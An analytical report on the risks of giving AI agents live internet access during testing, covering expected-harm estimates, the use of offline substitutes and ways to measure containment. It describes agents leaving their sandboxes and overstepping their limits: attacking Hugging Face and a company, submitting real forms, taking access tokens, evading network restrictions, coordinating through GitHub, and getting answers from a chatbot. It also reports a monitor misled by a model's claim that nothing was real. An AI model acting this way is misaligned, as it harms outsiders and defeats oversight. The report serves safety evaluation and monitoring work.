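In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) objected that the experiment wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, replied that he expected the lost time to be "pretty minimal", though recipients had reacted more negatively than his team would have predicted. He was probably right about the time, which would total ten hours if 300 people each spent two minutes on an email.

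But that estimate leaves out the distress, and it covers only one project. Fifty similar projects would use up 500 hours, and they would not spread the burden evenly. The agents wrote to some of the best-known people in computing, including Linus Torvalds and Geoffrey Hinton, and other projects' agents would probably choose many of the same names. Willison also saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic because the emails carried the name of its model, though the company had no part in the experiment.

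On 26 December Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and it soon banned comments and proposed code changes on GitHub as well. Agents must now ask a person at Sage to approve each message to a stranger. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith says that a message must offer the recipient substantial value, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. The new rule also requires Sage to spend time on every message, whereas previously the recipients spent almost all the human time. The rule still relies on agents following it, and Willison points out that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could sign up for another email account.

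### Adding up the risk

To compare frequent small harms with unlikely large ones, a tester can estimate the expected harm of a whole testing programme:

*expected harm = number of runs × chance of a boundary crossing per run × chance of harm given a crossing × average size of the harm*

A boundary crossing is an action whose effect reaches beyond the limits declared for the test, whether or not harm follows.

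Suppose a developer makes 100,000 runs and one run in 20,000 crosses the boundary. Half of the crossings do harm, and each harmful one costs outsiders $100,000. The developer should expect five crossings, 2.5 of them harmful, costing outsiders $250,000 in total, or $2.50 per run.

The crossing rate in this example is similar to the rate in Anthropic's first review, which found a crossing in about one run in 23,500. AISI's open-internet test had a far higher rate, about one run in 12. A small programme can therefore produce more crossings than a very large one, depending on the access it grants.

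Now suppose that one harmful crossing in a thousand costs $1 billion, perhaps because malicious code gets into software that many companies use. The average harm rises from $100,000 to about $1.1 million, and the expected total rises to about $2.75 million. More than 90 per cent of that total comes from an event that has only one chance in 400 of happening during the programme. In the other 399 cases, the developer's records would contain nothing worse than $100,000 incidents, and the developer would estimate the risk at around $2.50 per run when the true figure was $27.50.

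The formula can also underestimate harm if the tester uses the average harm from isolated crossings. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and cooperating agents can do damage that the same number of agents working separately could not. Some of the formula's factors also rise together. Anthropic observes that cyber evaluations favour persistence in working around obstacles and are "run many thousands of times", so the tests that are run most often may also have a high chance of a crossing in each run.

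The size of the harm is the hardest factor to estimate. Money measures lost working hours reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of the harm to a patient whose medical record leaks. A tester who converts everything into dollars could also accept irreversible harm to one person in exchange for small savings elsewhere. It would be better to set a separate ceiling on the chance of irreversible harm and use dollar estimates for losses that money can repair.

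Some of these incidents did no lasting damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the false homicide tip never reached a detective. These cases show that a crossing need not cause serious harm, which matters for the third factor in the formula. They are much weaker evidence about rare large losses, since most testers' records would contain none even if the risk were high. AISI itself reported that several of the attempts nearly succeeded. Even in the incident where it found no real-world harm, people had to deal with the agent's messages and code.

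A near miss can also be useful. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that AISI's public account let other evaluators examine weaknesses before discovering them through their own failures. That is a good reason to report near misses, but it doesn't make repeated ones acceptable. Others can also learn from a near miss only if the tester notices it and publishes what happened.

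### Why testers left alone take too much risk

A tester gains knowledge from a live test, and perhaps a better product or a stronger reputation, but strangers bear part of the harm if an agent goes too far. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality. A tester that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than it would if it bore all the harm itself.

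In the example above, suppose a better barrier would cost the developer $500,000 and prevent about $2.5 million of harm, or 90 per cent of the expected total. The barrier is well worth its price. But if the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm, the barrier saves it about $250,000, and the developer loses money by installing it. If the developer also judges the risk from a record with no large losses, the apparent saving falls to $22,500.

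Testers lose time and reputation when a test affects outsiders. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its cyber evaluations after finding signs that its models had reached the internet. However, testers can avoid much of these losses if nobody finds out, and Anthropic's cases showed that outsiders often don't. Testers therefore have the weakest financial reason to protect the people least able to notice an attack.

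This problem also arises in organizations without a profit motive. AISI has no commercial model to sell, yet it treated open internet access as an acceptable risk for too long. Sage is a charity, and according to Gizmodo, Binksmith defended the AI Village by citing what his team learns from observing the agents. He may be right about the value of that knowledge, but he was weighing a benefit to his own project against a burden on other people.

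It is harder to show that cost-shifting caused any particular failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar notes that, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw unauthorised communication between models in late May and nobody escalated its significance. A company that expected to pay for all the consequences might have investigated more thoroughly. But the team might also have misunderstood what it saw, in which case making the company pay more would not have helped much.

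Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology publication, argues that the team trying to measure a model's maximum capability should not decide alone whether a connection remains acceptable. It also says that testers should accept slower research and more expensive experiments as part of testing responsibly. This seems right, since some tests may be affordable only because third parties bear part of the risk, which the budget does not show.

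Third parties also benefit from tests. AISI says it exists to uncover dangerous behaviour before developers deploy more capable models widely, and the maintainer its agent targeted is among those who benefit from that work. Since testers don't receive all the benefits of what they learn, they may run too few tests and take too little care in each one. This is a good reason not to make testing so difficult that nobody does it. A funder or government can support more testing while still requiring more care.

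Public benefit does not by itself justify live access. Only knowledge that a closed test could not supply counts in favour of live access, because a closed test exposes no one. AISI learned something valuable when its agents used their connection against real people, but it had not anticipated this, so it had not accepted the risk to the maintainer in order to learn it. The maintainer also had to deal with the agent, although the benefit was spread across the public.

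### Causing a harm and failing to prevent one

Another defence of live testing is that criminals may soon have equally capable agents. AISI warns that behaviour like that in its incident could become more common as models become more capable and accessible. If third parties will face these attacks anyway, a test might add little to their risk and could reveal a weakness in time for them to fix it.

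The argument is strongest for older models and for models that anyone can download, because attackers can already use them. It is much weaker for the tests described earlier. AISI used configurations that were not commercially available, and an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Tests like these can expose outsiders to a capability before criminals have it. And if a test agent copies a company's database, the company is no safer from criminals unless someone tells it what happened and it fixes the weakness.

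Most people also think that causing a harm needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent one. A tester whose agent breaks into a company has helped to cause a harm, whereas one that gives up a live test, and so misses a danger that a criminal later exploits, has only failed to prevent it. Similarly, we would not forgive a fire brigade for burning down a stranger's house for practice, even if the practice later helped it save other houses, though we may forgive it for arriving too late at a fire.

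A tester starts the agent, gives it a hacking task and, in many cases, removes the filters that would have protected outsiders. Even if it never told the agent to attack an outsider, it is more like the operator of a leaking factory than a passer-by who fails to help. The operator didn't intend the leak, but it chose to run the plant and was in the best position to prevent the damage.

Some people reject the distinction and judge an action only by its results. They would still need to show that the results favour live access. In the worked example, the tester would need evidence that the connection would prevent at least $2.75 million of harm that a closed test would not. People who accept the distinction would ask for more, because they think preventing slightly more harm than one causes does not justify imposing the risk on someone who never agreed to it.

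## Does a valid test need the live internet?

Most tests do not need the live internet to be valid. Evaluators can copy much of what an agent needs from the internet into a closed environment, and the parts they cannot copy are mostly other people and their systems. But a closed test can miss a dangerous capability, and a developer might then release the model with too little protection.

### The case for realism

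Technology companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the malware and apps they examine cannot do damage elsewhere. That practice is now in dispute, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, says that benchmarking a model's capabilities requires getting it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav has a stake in the debate because Irregular supplies such environments and left some of them connected by mistake, but that does not determine whether his argument is sound.

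A real attacker can read documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. An agent tested without these resources may fail at a task that it would complete for a criminal who gave it internet access, so the test would understate its capability. AISI had a similar reason for opening its July test to the internet.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, add that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real networks difficult. In most real breaches, attackers reuse stolen credentials, combine several misconfigurations, trick users or exploit unpatched flaws, and one isolated challenge can't easily include all of that. They also note that leading models scored around 50 per cent or below on several security benchmarks while criminals were already using AI successfully. This mismatch is weaker evidence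 against the benchmarks than it looks, because a criminal can supply skills that the model lacks and needs only some of the attempts to work.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that its setting is artificial. The size of this effect probably varies between models, since extra clues about the situation changed Opus 4.7's behaviour much more than Mythos 5's in Anthropic's follow-up experiments. A simulation could make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model acts harmfully only because it detects that nothing is real.

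A live connection doesn't guarantee that the model will recognize it as real. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, mistook the real internet for a replica. An evaluator who opens a connection to make a test convincing may put outsiders at risk and still not convince the model.

### Comparing closed and live scores

Lin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between a benchmark and a live network. They ran GPT-5 in two scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work. CyAgent already existed, and the researchers built ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor hands tasks to several agents at once. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, ARTEMIS solved 48.6 per cent and CyAgent 45.9 per cent, a difference the researchers put down to chance. On a live university network, where they awarded points for the difficulty and seriousness of each flaw, ARTEMIS scored 53.2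 and CyAgent 19.4.

From the Cybench scores alone, the two agents would have seemed about equally capable, which supports Lahav. But Cybench's challenges involve single machines, and the university network had about 8,000. The tests therefore differed in size as well as in live access, and a large simulated network might have shown the same gap between the agents. Each live score also came from a single run. Lin and colleagues plan to build runnable replicas of such environments, so they apparently expect a replica to keep much of what mattered.

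Even a test on a real target can greatly understate a model's capability. GPT-5's two live scores came from the same network, but the score with the better scaffold was nearly three times as high. A tester worried about missing a capability could first improve the scaffold, which doesn't expose anyone to risk.

### What open access does to a score

An agent that can reach the open internet may look up the answers to its test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that Hugging Face hosted the answers to the test OpenAI's agents were taking. The agents mostly targeted the scorer, but one that downloaded the answers could have earned full marks without finding any flaws. This risk is especially high for benchmarks built from published vulnerabilities, because descriptions of the flaws are already online.

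On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the search tool it was given returned nothing useful, and the agent found a way to question a public chatbot. If the chatbot had correctly named the author, a grader that checked only the final answer would have credited the agent with the chatbot's work.

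Real attackers look things up too, which is a fair reason to allow open access when the tester wants to know how much damage an agent could do with every resource available. It doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether the model can discover something new. The live web also changes from day to day, so two models tested a month apart may have faced different tests.

Most tasks need only particular resources. AISI's agents needed tools, which an evaluator can often install beforehand or serve from an internal store. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

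Preparing those resources takes a lot of work, though. An OpenAI security engineer, cited in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), says that training runs need many different tools and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change environments. Somebody has to anticipate what each task requires, and if they forget something, the agent can't complete the task. Agents given impossible tasks caused many of the incidents described earlier.

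### Simulations, copies and recordings

A simulated network lets the tester reset everything and repeat a run hundreds of times. The tester also knows where the flaws are, which makes scoring easier. The simulation lacks the clutter and users of a real network, except where its builder has imitated them. It can still bring out alarming behaviour, such as the unsanctioned supply-chain attacks that GPT-6 Astra attempted in AISI's simulations, but the tester cannot learn from a simulated maintainer whether a real one would have accepted the code.

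Local copies of software preserve the actual program, including its undiscovered flaws. OpenAI used this method in a large exercise described in October 2026. Diario TI reports that the company gave teams of agents isolated copies of its own infrastructure, with code and configuration details, and told them to look for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI then contributed security patches to the Linux kernel and several other open-source projects. Finding new flaws in widely used software is one of the capabilities testers most want to measure, and these agents demonstrated it on copies.

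OpenAI owned this infrastructure, so it could copy it in detail. Evaluators rarely know how someone else's system is configured, and they cannot copy a commercial web service without its owner's help.

For simpler website tasks, a copy of the page may be enough. In October 2026 Anthropic published further cases of its models misusing live sites during internal work. In one, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms and stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. A copy of each form, with the same buttons, would have revealed that mistake without sending anything to anyone.

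A copy protects outsiders only if it replaces the live connection. In another of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The model filled in and submitted the real form instead.

The same applies to services where agents publish their work. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, a model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. OpenAI reports that the model followed the benchmark's instructions, got past its network restrictions and posted publicly. A private stand-in for GitHub would have let OpenAI see which instruction the model followed while keeping the post inside the company.

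Testers can also test a safeguard by replaying a recording. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is useful evidence about a repeat of the same attack, but OpenAI designed the system after studying that attack, and agents in a recording cannot change their behaviour in response to a safeguard.

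### OpenAI's stored web

OpenAI announced on 23 October 2026 that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company considers a connection useful for teaching models to browse, but believes it also gives a capable, misaligned agent the chance to affect outside systems.

OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" to use in place of the internet. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* describes an internal search index, stored copies of web pages and a message board. Agents keep their browsers and coding tools and can practise searching, using applications and working with other agents. They cannot see a page's current version, and stored pages can reproduce only some of a live site's responses to visitors. According to UNN, nobody yet knows how well the method works compared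 with training on the open internet.

The offline world is not perfectly sealed. OpenAI was already using it on 20 September, when the agent looking for the blog's author got outside, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI also kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that red-teaming agents OpenAI had told to look for ways out found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. The company has since patched the vulnerabilities and tightened its network restrictions.

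An air gap would remove those connections, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then more or less have to work inside the data centres. He doubted that the gain in security would justify this. OpenAI says that its existing measures to meet new security standards have already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Training offline also only delays the model's contact with the live internet. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access in deployment. Once a model reaches internal use, OpenAI's employees can give it wider internet access. A model that behaved well on stored pages may then encounter situations those pages never contained, but it will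 have undergone more checks by then.

OpenAI says the policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it has not said what those improvements would be. Anthropic has gone further on evaluations, restricting live access in all its internal ones until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others. Giving up a public evaluation means other people can no longer compare the model's score with those of its rivals.

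### Real targets whose owners agreed

Lin and colleagues compared ten security professionals with eight agent set-ups, two of which used ARTEMIS, on the live public and private computer science networks of a large research university. The university had agreed to the test. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs.

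The permissions covered both the participants and the target network. A human-subjects review board approved the study, and the professionals agreed to have their sessions recorded. The university's disclosure policy protected testers who reported flaws and prohibited destructive or excessively disruptive actions. Testing was limited to an explicit list of subnets, which excluded outside vendors and cloud providers. The researchers also treated phishing, account lockouts and service outages as unsafe activity.

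A researcher watched every agent as it worked, while one of the university's IT staff watched the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting the machine's connection. They saw no agent leave the permitted scope or do anything unsafe.

The better ARTEMIS set-up, which combined several companies' models, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its submissions were valid. Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals, and two refused the task. The university bore the risk of the test but also benefited from it, because it fixed every reported flaw before the researchers published.

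This design keeps the messiness of a real network but leaves out some of the threat scenario that Lahav wants. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the study could not show whether an agent would get past alert defenders. The rules also excluded phishing, one of the ways real attackers get in.

The clean safety record is encouraging, but it comes from only eight runs. If agents crossed the boundary in one run in 12, as they did in AISI's test, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no crossings in eight runs. The study also used models from 2025, and three of the eight set-ups found nothing. ARTEMIS could search the web during the test, so outsiders' safety depended partly on the people watching. Having one watcher for each agent is feasible in a study of this size, but it would be very hard to arrange on the scale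 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed.

### Missing a danger or harming an outsider

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators could overlook fewer dangerous capabilities (false negatives) and overstate fewer (false positives) if developers let them inspect more of the model and gave them more time. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra weeks would burden the developer but put no third party at risk.

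A false negative can do more damage than a single test. If a developer releases a dangerous model to millions of people with weak filters, many of them could misuse it before anyone notices. The developer can add filters later, unless it has published the model's weights and can no longer recall them. Live access is worth the risk only if it prevents enough of this harm:

*value of live access = chance that closed tests miss a danger × chance that the live test finds it × harm avoided by finding it*

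Suppose closed tests have a 5 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability, a live test would find a missed capability half the time, and finding it would avoid $200 million of harm. Live access is then worth $5 million, more than the $2.75 million of expected harm to outsiders in the earlier example. If the developer first builds a better scaffold and a larger simulated network, and the chance of a miss falls to 2 per cent, the same live access is worth only $2 million, which is less than the expected harm.

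The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why testers should try the substitutes first. A tester who compares live access with a poor closed test will overestimate how much it adds.

The last factor also depends on whether the result would change anybody's decision. A developer that cannot rule out a capability could protect the release as if the model had it. If the model lacks it, customers would face needless refusals or a delay. Those are real drawbacks, but they fall mostly on the developer and its customers, who can complain or go elsewhere, a choice the maintainer in AISI's test did not have.

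### Where live access adds enough

| What the tester wants to know | Substitute | What the live internet would add |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find new flaws in software? | Local copies | Little, and it may let the agent look up answers |
| Can it work through a large, untidy network? | A simulated network, then a consenting owner's | Little beyond what the consenting network provides |
| Can it deceive people? | Volunteers who have agreed to take part | Reactions from people who suspect nothing |
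| Does it respect its limits? | A simulation with tempting targets | Stronger evidence, if the model believes the setting is real |
| Can it search the web and fill in forms? | Stored pages and copied forms | Current pages and unexpected failures |
| Does a finished product work on today's web? | Only partial ones | The conditions in which people will use it |

Live access is hardest to justify for hacking tests with reduced safeguards, the very tests for which Lahav and others defend it. An evaluator can supply the documentation and tools that an attacker would download. It can also plant fake leaked passwords in a stored copy of the web and see whether the agent uses them. The live internet adds only strangers' real passwords, machines and trust, and an agent would have to put someone at risk to show that it can exploit those.

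Live access is most useful near the end of development, when a company needs to know whether a browsing agent can cope with sites that change or break. By then the agent can run with the filters and monitoring that customers will have. Many of these tests can use the company's own sites or sites whose owners have agreed.

Some tests will need the wider web, perhaps to check whether an agent gives correct answers about current events. The tester can restrict the agent to reading pages, which makes harm less likely but does not rule it out. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server for data that the public normally has to pay for.

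## How is containment measured?

Testers can measure containment by checking a test environment against its written specification, counting the runs in which an agent crosses the boundary, and timing how long they take to respond. They usually publish a count of known crossings. Readers can learn little from that count unless they also know how many runs had a route to the outside and how many crossings the monitoring would have missed.

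### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Match to specification | Environments whose real connections, tools and safeguards match the written plan, divided by environments checked |
| Crossing rate | Runs with at least one boundary crossing, divided by all runs |
| Detection rate | Crossings that monitoring brings to a person's attention, divided by all crossings |
| Time to notice | From the first crossing until the tester recognises it |
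| Time to stop | From recognition until the last affected run ends |
| Time to tell | From recognition until the third party receives a notice |
| Auditability | Past runs whose set-up and actions the tester can reconstruct, divided by all past runs |

A crossing rate should normally count runs, not actions or incidents. AISI catalogued 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, mostly by one agent, so counting actions would make one persistent agent look like a widespread problem. Counting incidents can understate the problem. Anthropic treats the Opus 4.7 case as one incident, although four separate runs attacked the company.

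Runs also differ in length. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model attacked only its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A tester who had ended the run after 1,000 actions would have recorded it as clean. A rate from short runs is therefore weak evidence about long ones, and testers should publish run lengths beside the rate.

### Checking the environment against its specification

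A specification sets out which destinations an agent may reach, which tools it has, which safeguards are on and what the prompt tells it. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts said there was no internet access, but the machines had it.

The simplest check is to send a request from inside the sandbox to a server that the tester owns. If the request arrives, the environment has failed. If it doesn't, the tester knows only that one route was closed at that moment, and still has to check the custom tools, the scorer and any tools that the model's provider runs. A later configuration change can reopen a route, so Anthropic has good reason to ask its outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Adversarial testing, in which people or models look for weaknesses in a sandbox, can find faults that a configuration check misses. AISI introduced a benchmark for it, SandboxEscapeBench,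 in March 2026.

An environment can match its specification and still be dangerous. AISI's July test, for example, would have passed this check because AISI meant it to have open internet access. Someone still has to judge whether the specification itself was appropriate.

Published figures on this measure are scarce. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. It did not say how many it found. The closest figure to a rate comes from training environments, more than 10 per cent of which Anthropic flagged during a month-long freeze that began in April 2026. The problems included misconfigurations, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Not all of them matter for containment, but the figure suggests that environments often differ from what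 their builders intended.

### What clean runs can prove

Suppose that every run has the same chance *p* of a crossing and that no run influences another. The chance that all *n* runs are clean is then:

*(1 − p)^n*

The 95 per cent upper bound is the crossing rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no crossings in *n* trials falls to 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

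To show that crossings happen in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one of them has a crossing, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total. Small studies prove very little by this standard. The eight clean runs on a university network, described earlier, rule out only rates above about 31 per cent. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few runs, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

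Thirty thousand runs would take a lot of computing. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 30,000 runs would occupy one agent for 34 years, or 1,000 agents for 12.5 days. A large developer could manage that, but most outside evaluators could not.

Even a crossing rate of 1 in 10,000 might not be low enough. At that rate, a developer that made 141,006 runs, as many as Anthropic reviewed in July, could expect about 14 crossings.

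A bigger difficulty is that containment faults often belong to an environment and affect every run in it. A tester with 1,000 clean runs in each of 30 environments has good evidence about those environments, but much weaker evidence about the next one it builds. For estimating how often a new environment has a fault, the sample size is 30, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to a fault in a single scenario, and no number of clean runs in its other scenarios would have revealed it.

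### The rates in AISI's test

AISI's July test had enough crossings to estimate a rate. The 95 per cent intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula that works reasonably well for small samples. Each interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the result, and about 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

| Models | Runs with a crossing | Rate | 95% interval |
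|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The figure of nine for Mythos 5 is ten minus one, because AISI attributes one of the ten runs to GPT-5.6 Sol and every remaining action to Mythos 5. The rule of three gives a slightly lower limit for the last row, 6.8 per cent, because it puts the whole 5 per cent chance of error on one side.

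The overall rate of 8.2 per cent is the least useful of these numbers because it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. More Mythos 5 runs would probably have raised it. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the intervals overlap, and GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate could be anywhere from 1 run in 200 to 1 in 7.

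The runs weren't independent, although all of this assumes they were. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts and files. After that, a crossing in one run made a crossing in the next more likely. The error in the task prompt, which affected multiple runs, probably had a similar effect.

When runs resemble one another, each adds less information than a fresh run would. A common correction is:

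*effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

Here *m* is the number of runs in each connected group and *r* is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (always the same). AISI's post gives neither number. If the 43 Mythos 5 runs fell into groups of five with an *r* of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 14 independent runs, and the interval would widen from 11–35 per cent to 8–48 per cent.

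The sharing may also have changed the rate itself, which wider intervals don't correct for. Some later agents might never have crossed the boundary without a ready-to-use account. In that case, 21 per cent overstates how often a Mythos 5 agent would cross alone. It might also understate how often agents in a larger group would cross.

The problem is far worse in OpenAI's case, where about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had communicated with one another and shared a plan, so reporting a crossing rate of 58 per cent would be a mistake. For estimating how often such a plan arises, the episode is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

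### Why three in 141,000 is not a failure rate

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six runs, after reviewing 141,006 runs. The crossing rate was therefore about one run in 23,500. Counting incidents instead of runs gives about one in 47,000, which makes crossings look half as common.

That rate still says little about what the models do when they have a connection. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and Anthropic says that most of its cyber evaluations use environments with no connection. A run in a sealed environment may be clean only because the agent had no way out. It helps to split the rate in two:

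*chance of a crossing per run = chance that the run has a route out × chance that the agent crosses if it has one*

Anthropic's July account doesn't include the number of runs that had a route out, so the published numbers are consistent with very different crossing rates among those runs. If 1 per cent of runs had a route out, the six crossings came from 1,410 exposed runs, a rate of 1 in 235. If only 100 runs did, the rate was 6 per cent, which is close to AISI's overall figure.

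The combined rate is still useful for estimating the expected harm of the same programme if nothing changes, as in the earlier worked example. It would give a badly wrong estimate to a tester deciding whether to open a connection, because opening one raises the first factor to 1.

Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations has the same weakness unless most of those simulations were connected. Anthropic's later search is a more extreme example. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the known incidents account for seven runs. The resulting rate of one in 69 million mostly reflects how widely Anthropic searched.

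### Crossings that nobody sees

A tester can count only the crossings it finds. If its monitoring misses some, the count will be too low, and a record with no crossings at all may simply reflect poor monitoring. The detection rate has several parts:

*detection rate = share of runs monitored × share of crossings flagged in those runs × share of flags that people handle correctly*

Each part has failed in practice. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the crossings in the transcripts it checks, but runs on only a tenth of transcripts, will find about 9 per cent of all crossings. Anthropic's July search was much broader, but it missed the January incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the run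 could continue.

The most direct way to measure how often monitoring detects crossings is to plant test events. The tester adds harmless imitations of a crossing to its runs, such as a script contacting a server the tester owns, and counts how many the monitoring flags. If it flags 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 70 to 97 per cent.

The tester can use this catch rate to correct its count. If the monitoring catches 90 per cent of crossings and found nine real ones, the best estimate of the true number is 9 ÷ 0.9, or 10. Across the interval for the catch rate, the estimate runs from about 9 to 13. The correction also applies when the monitoring finds no crossings. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 33,000 runs with no detected crossings if the monitoring catches 90 per cent of them, and about 43,000 if it catches 70 per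 cent.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic transcripts of harmful behaviour and check whether their monitors flag them. Anthropic publishes how often a monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often they get through the later filters and reach a person. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 synthetic transcripts and a later filter discards six of those, staff see only 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent.

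Planted events may also be easier to spot than real ones. Anthropic tested an existing monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact on three of its real incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only around 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. A test using planted events without misleading reasoning could have shown a 90 per cent detection rate for a monitor that still missed the Mythos 5 incident.

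Real examples would make better tests, but few are public. METR released *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, because researchers had few ways to check how accurate their monitors were. Checking whether a method finds incidents that are already known is a weaker test. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

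A detection rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything will catch every crossing. Anthropic's product filters for hacking would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on. But they flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

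Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when crossings are rare. Suppose a developer makes 100,000 runs, five of which cross the boundary. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of crossings and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms and four or five correct ones. A reviewer who has dismissed 200 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

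### How long the responses took

The table gives rough figures for two of the delays, based on dates that testers have published. Where a tester gave only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | First crossing to recognition by the tester | Recognition to telling the third party |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's open-internet test | About 3 days | Up to 7 days for GitHub |
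| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 12 days after they reached the internet; 9 days after they broke in | Same day |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three July incidents | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, January incident with Opus 4.6 | 182 to 242 days | At most 40 days |
| Anthropic, false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |

In every case except AISI's, the tester took much longer to recognise the crossing than to tell the third party. Anthropic took three days to notify two of the organisations, but the crossing that affected one of them may have gone undetected for almost four months before that. Faster detection would have helped these third parties much more than faster notices.

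The time taken to stop a run is harder to compare. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, whereas Anthropic discovered its incidents in later reviews, after the runs had ended. The January run, for example, ended because the model had used up its allowance of text.

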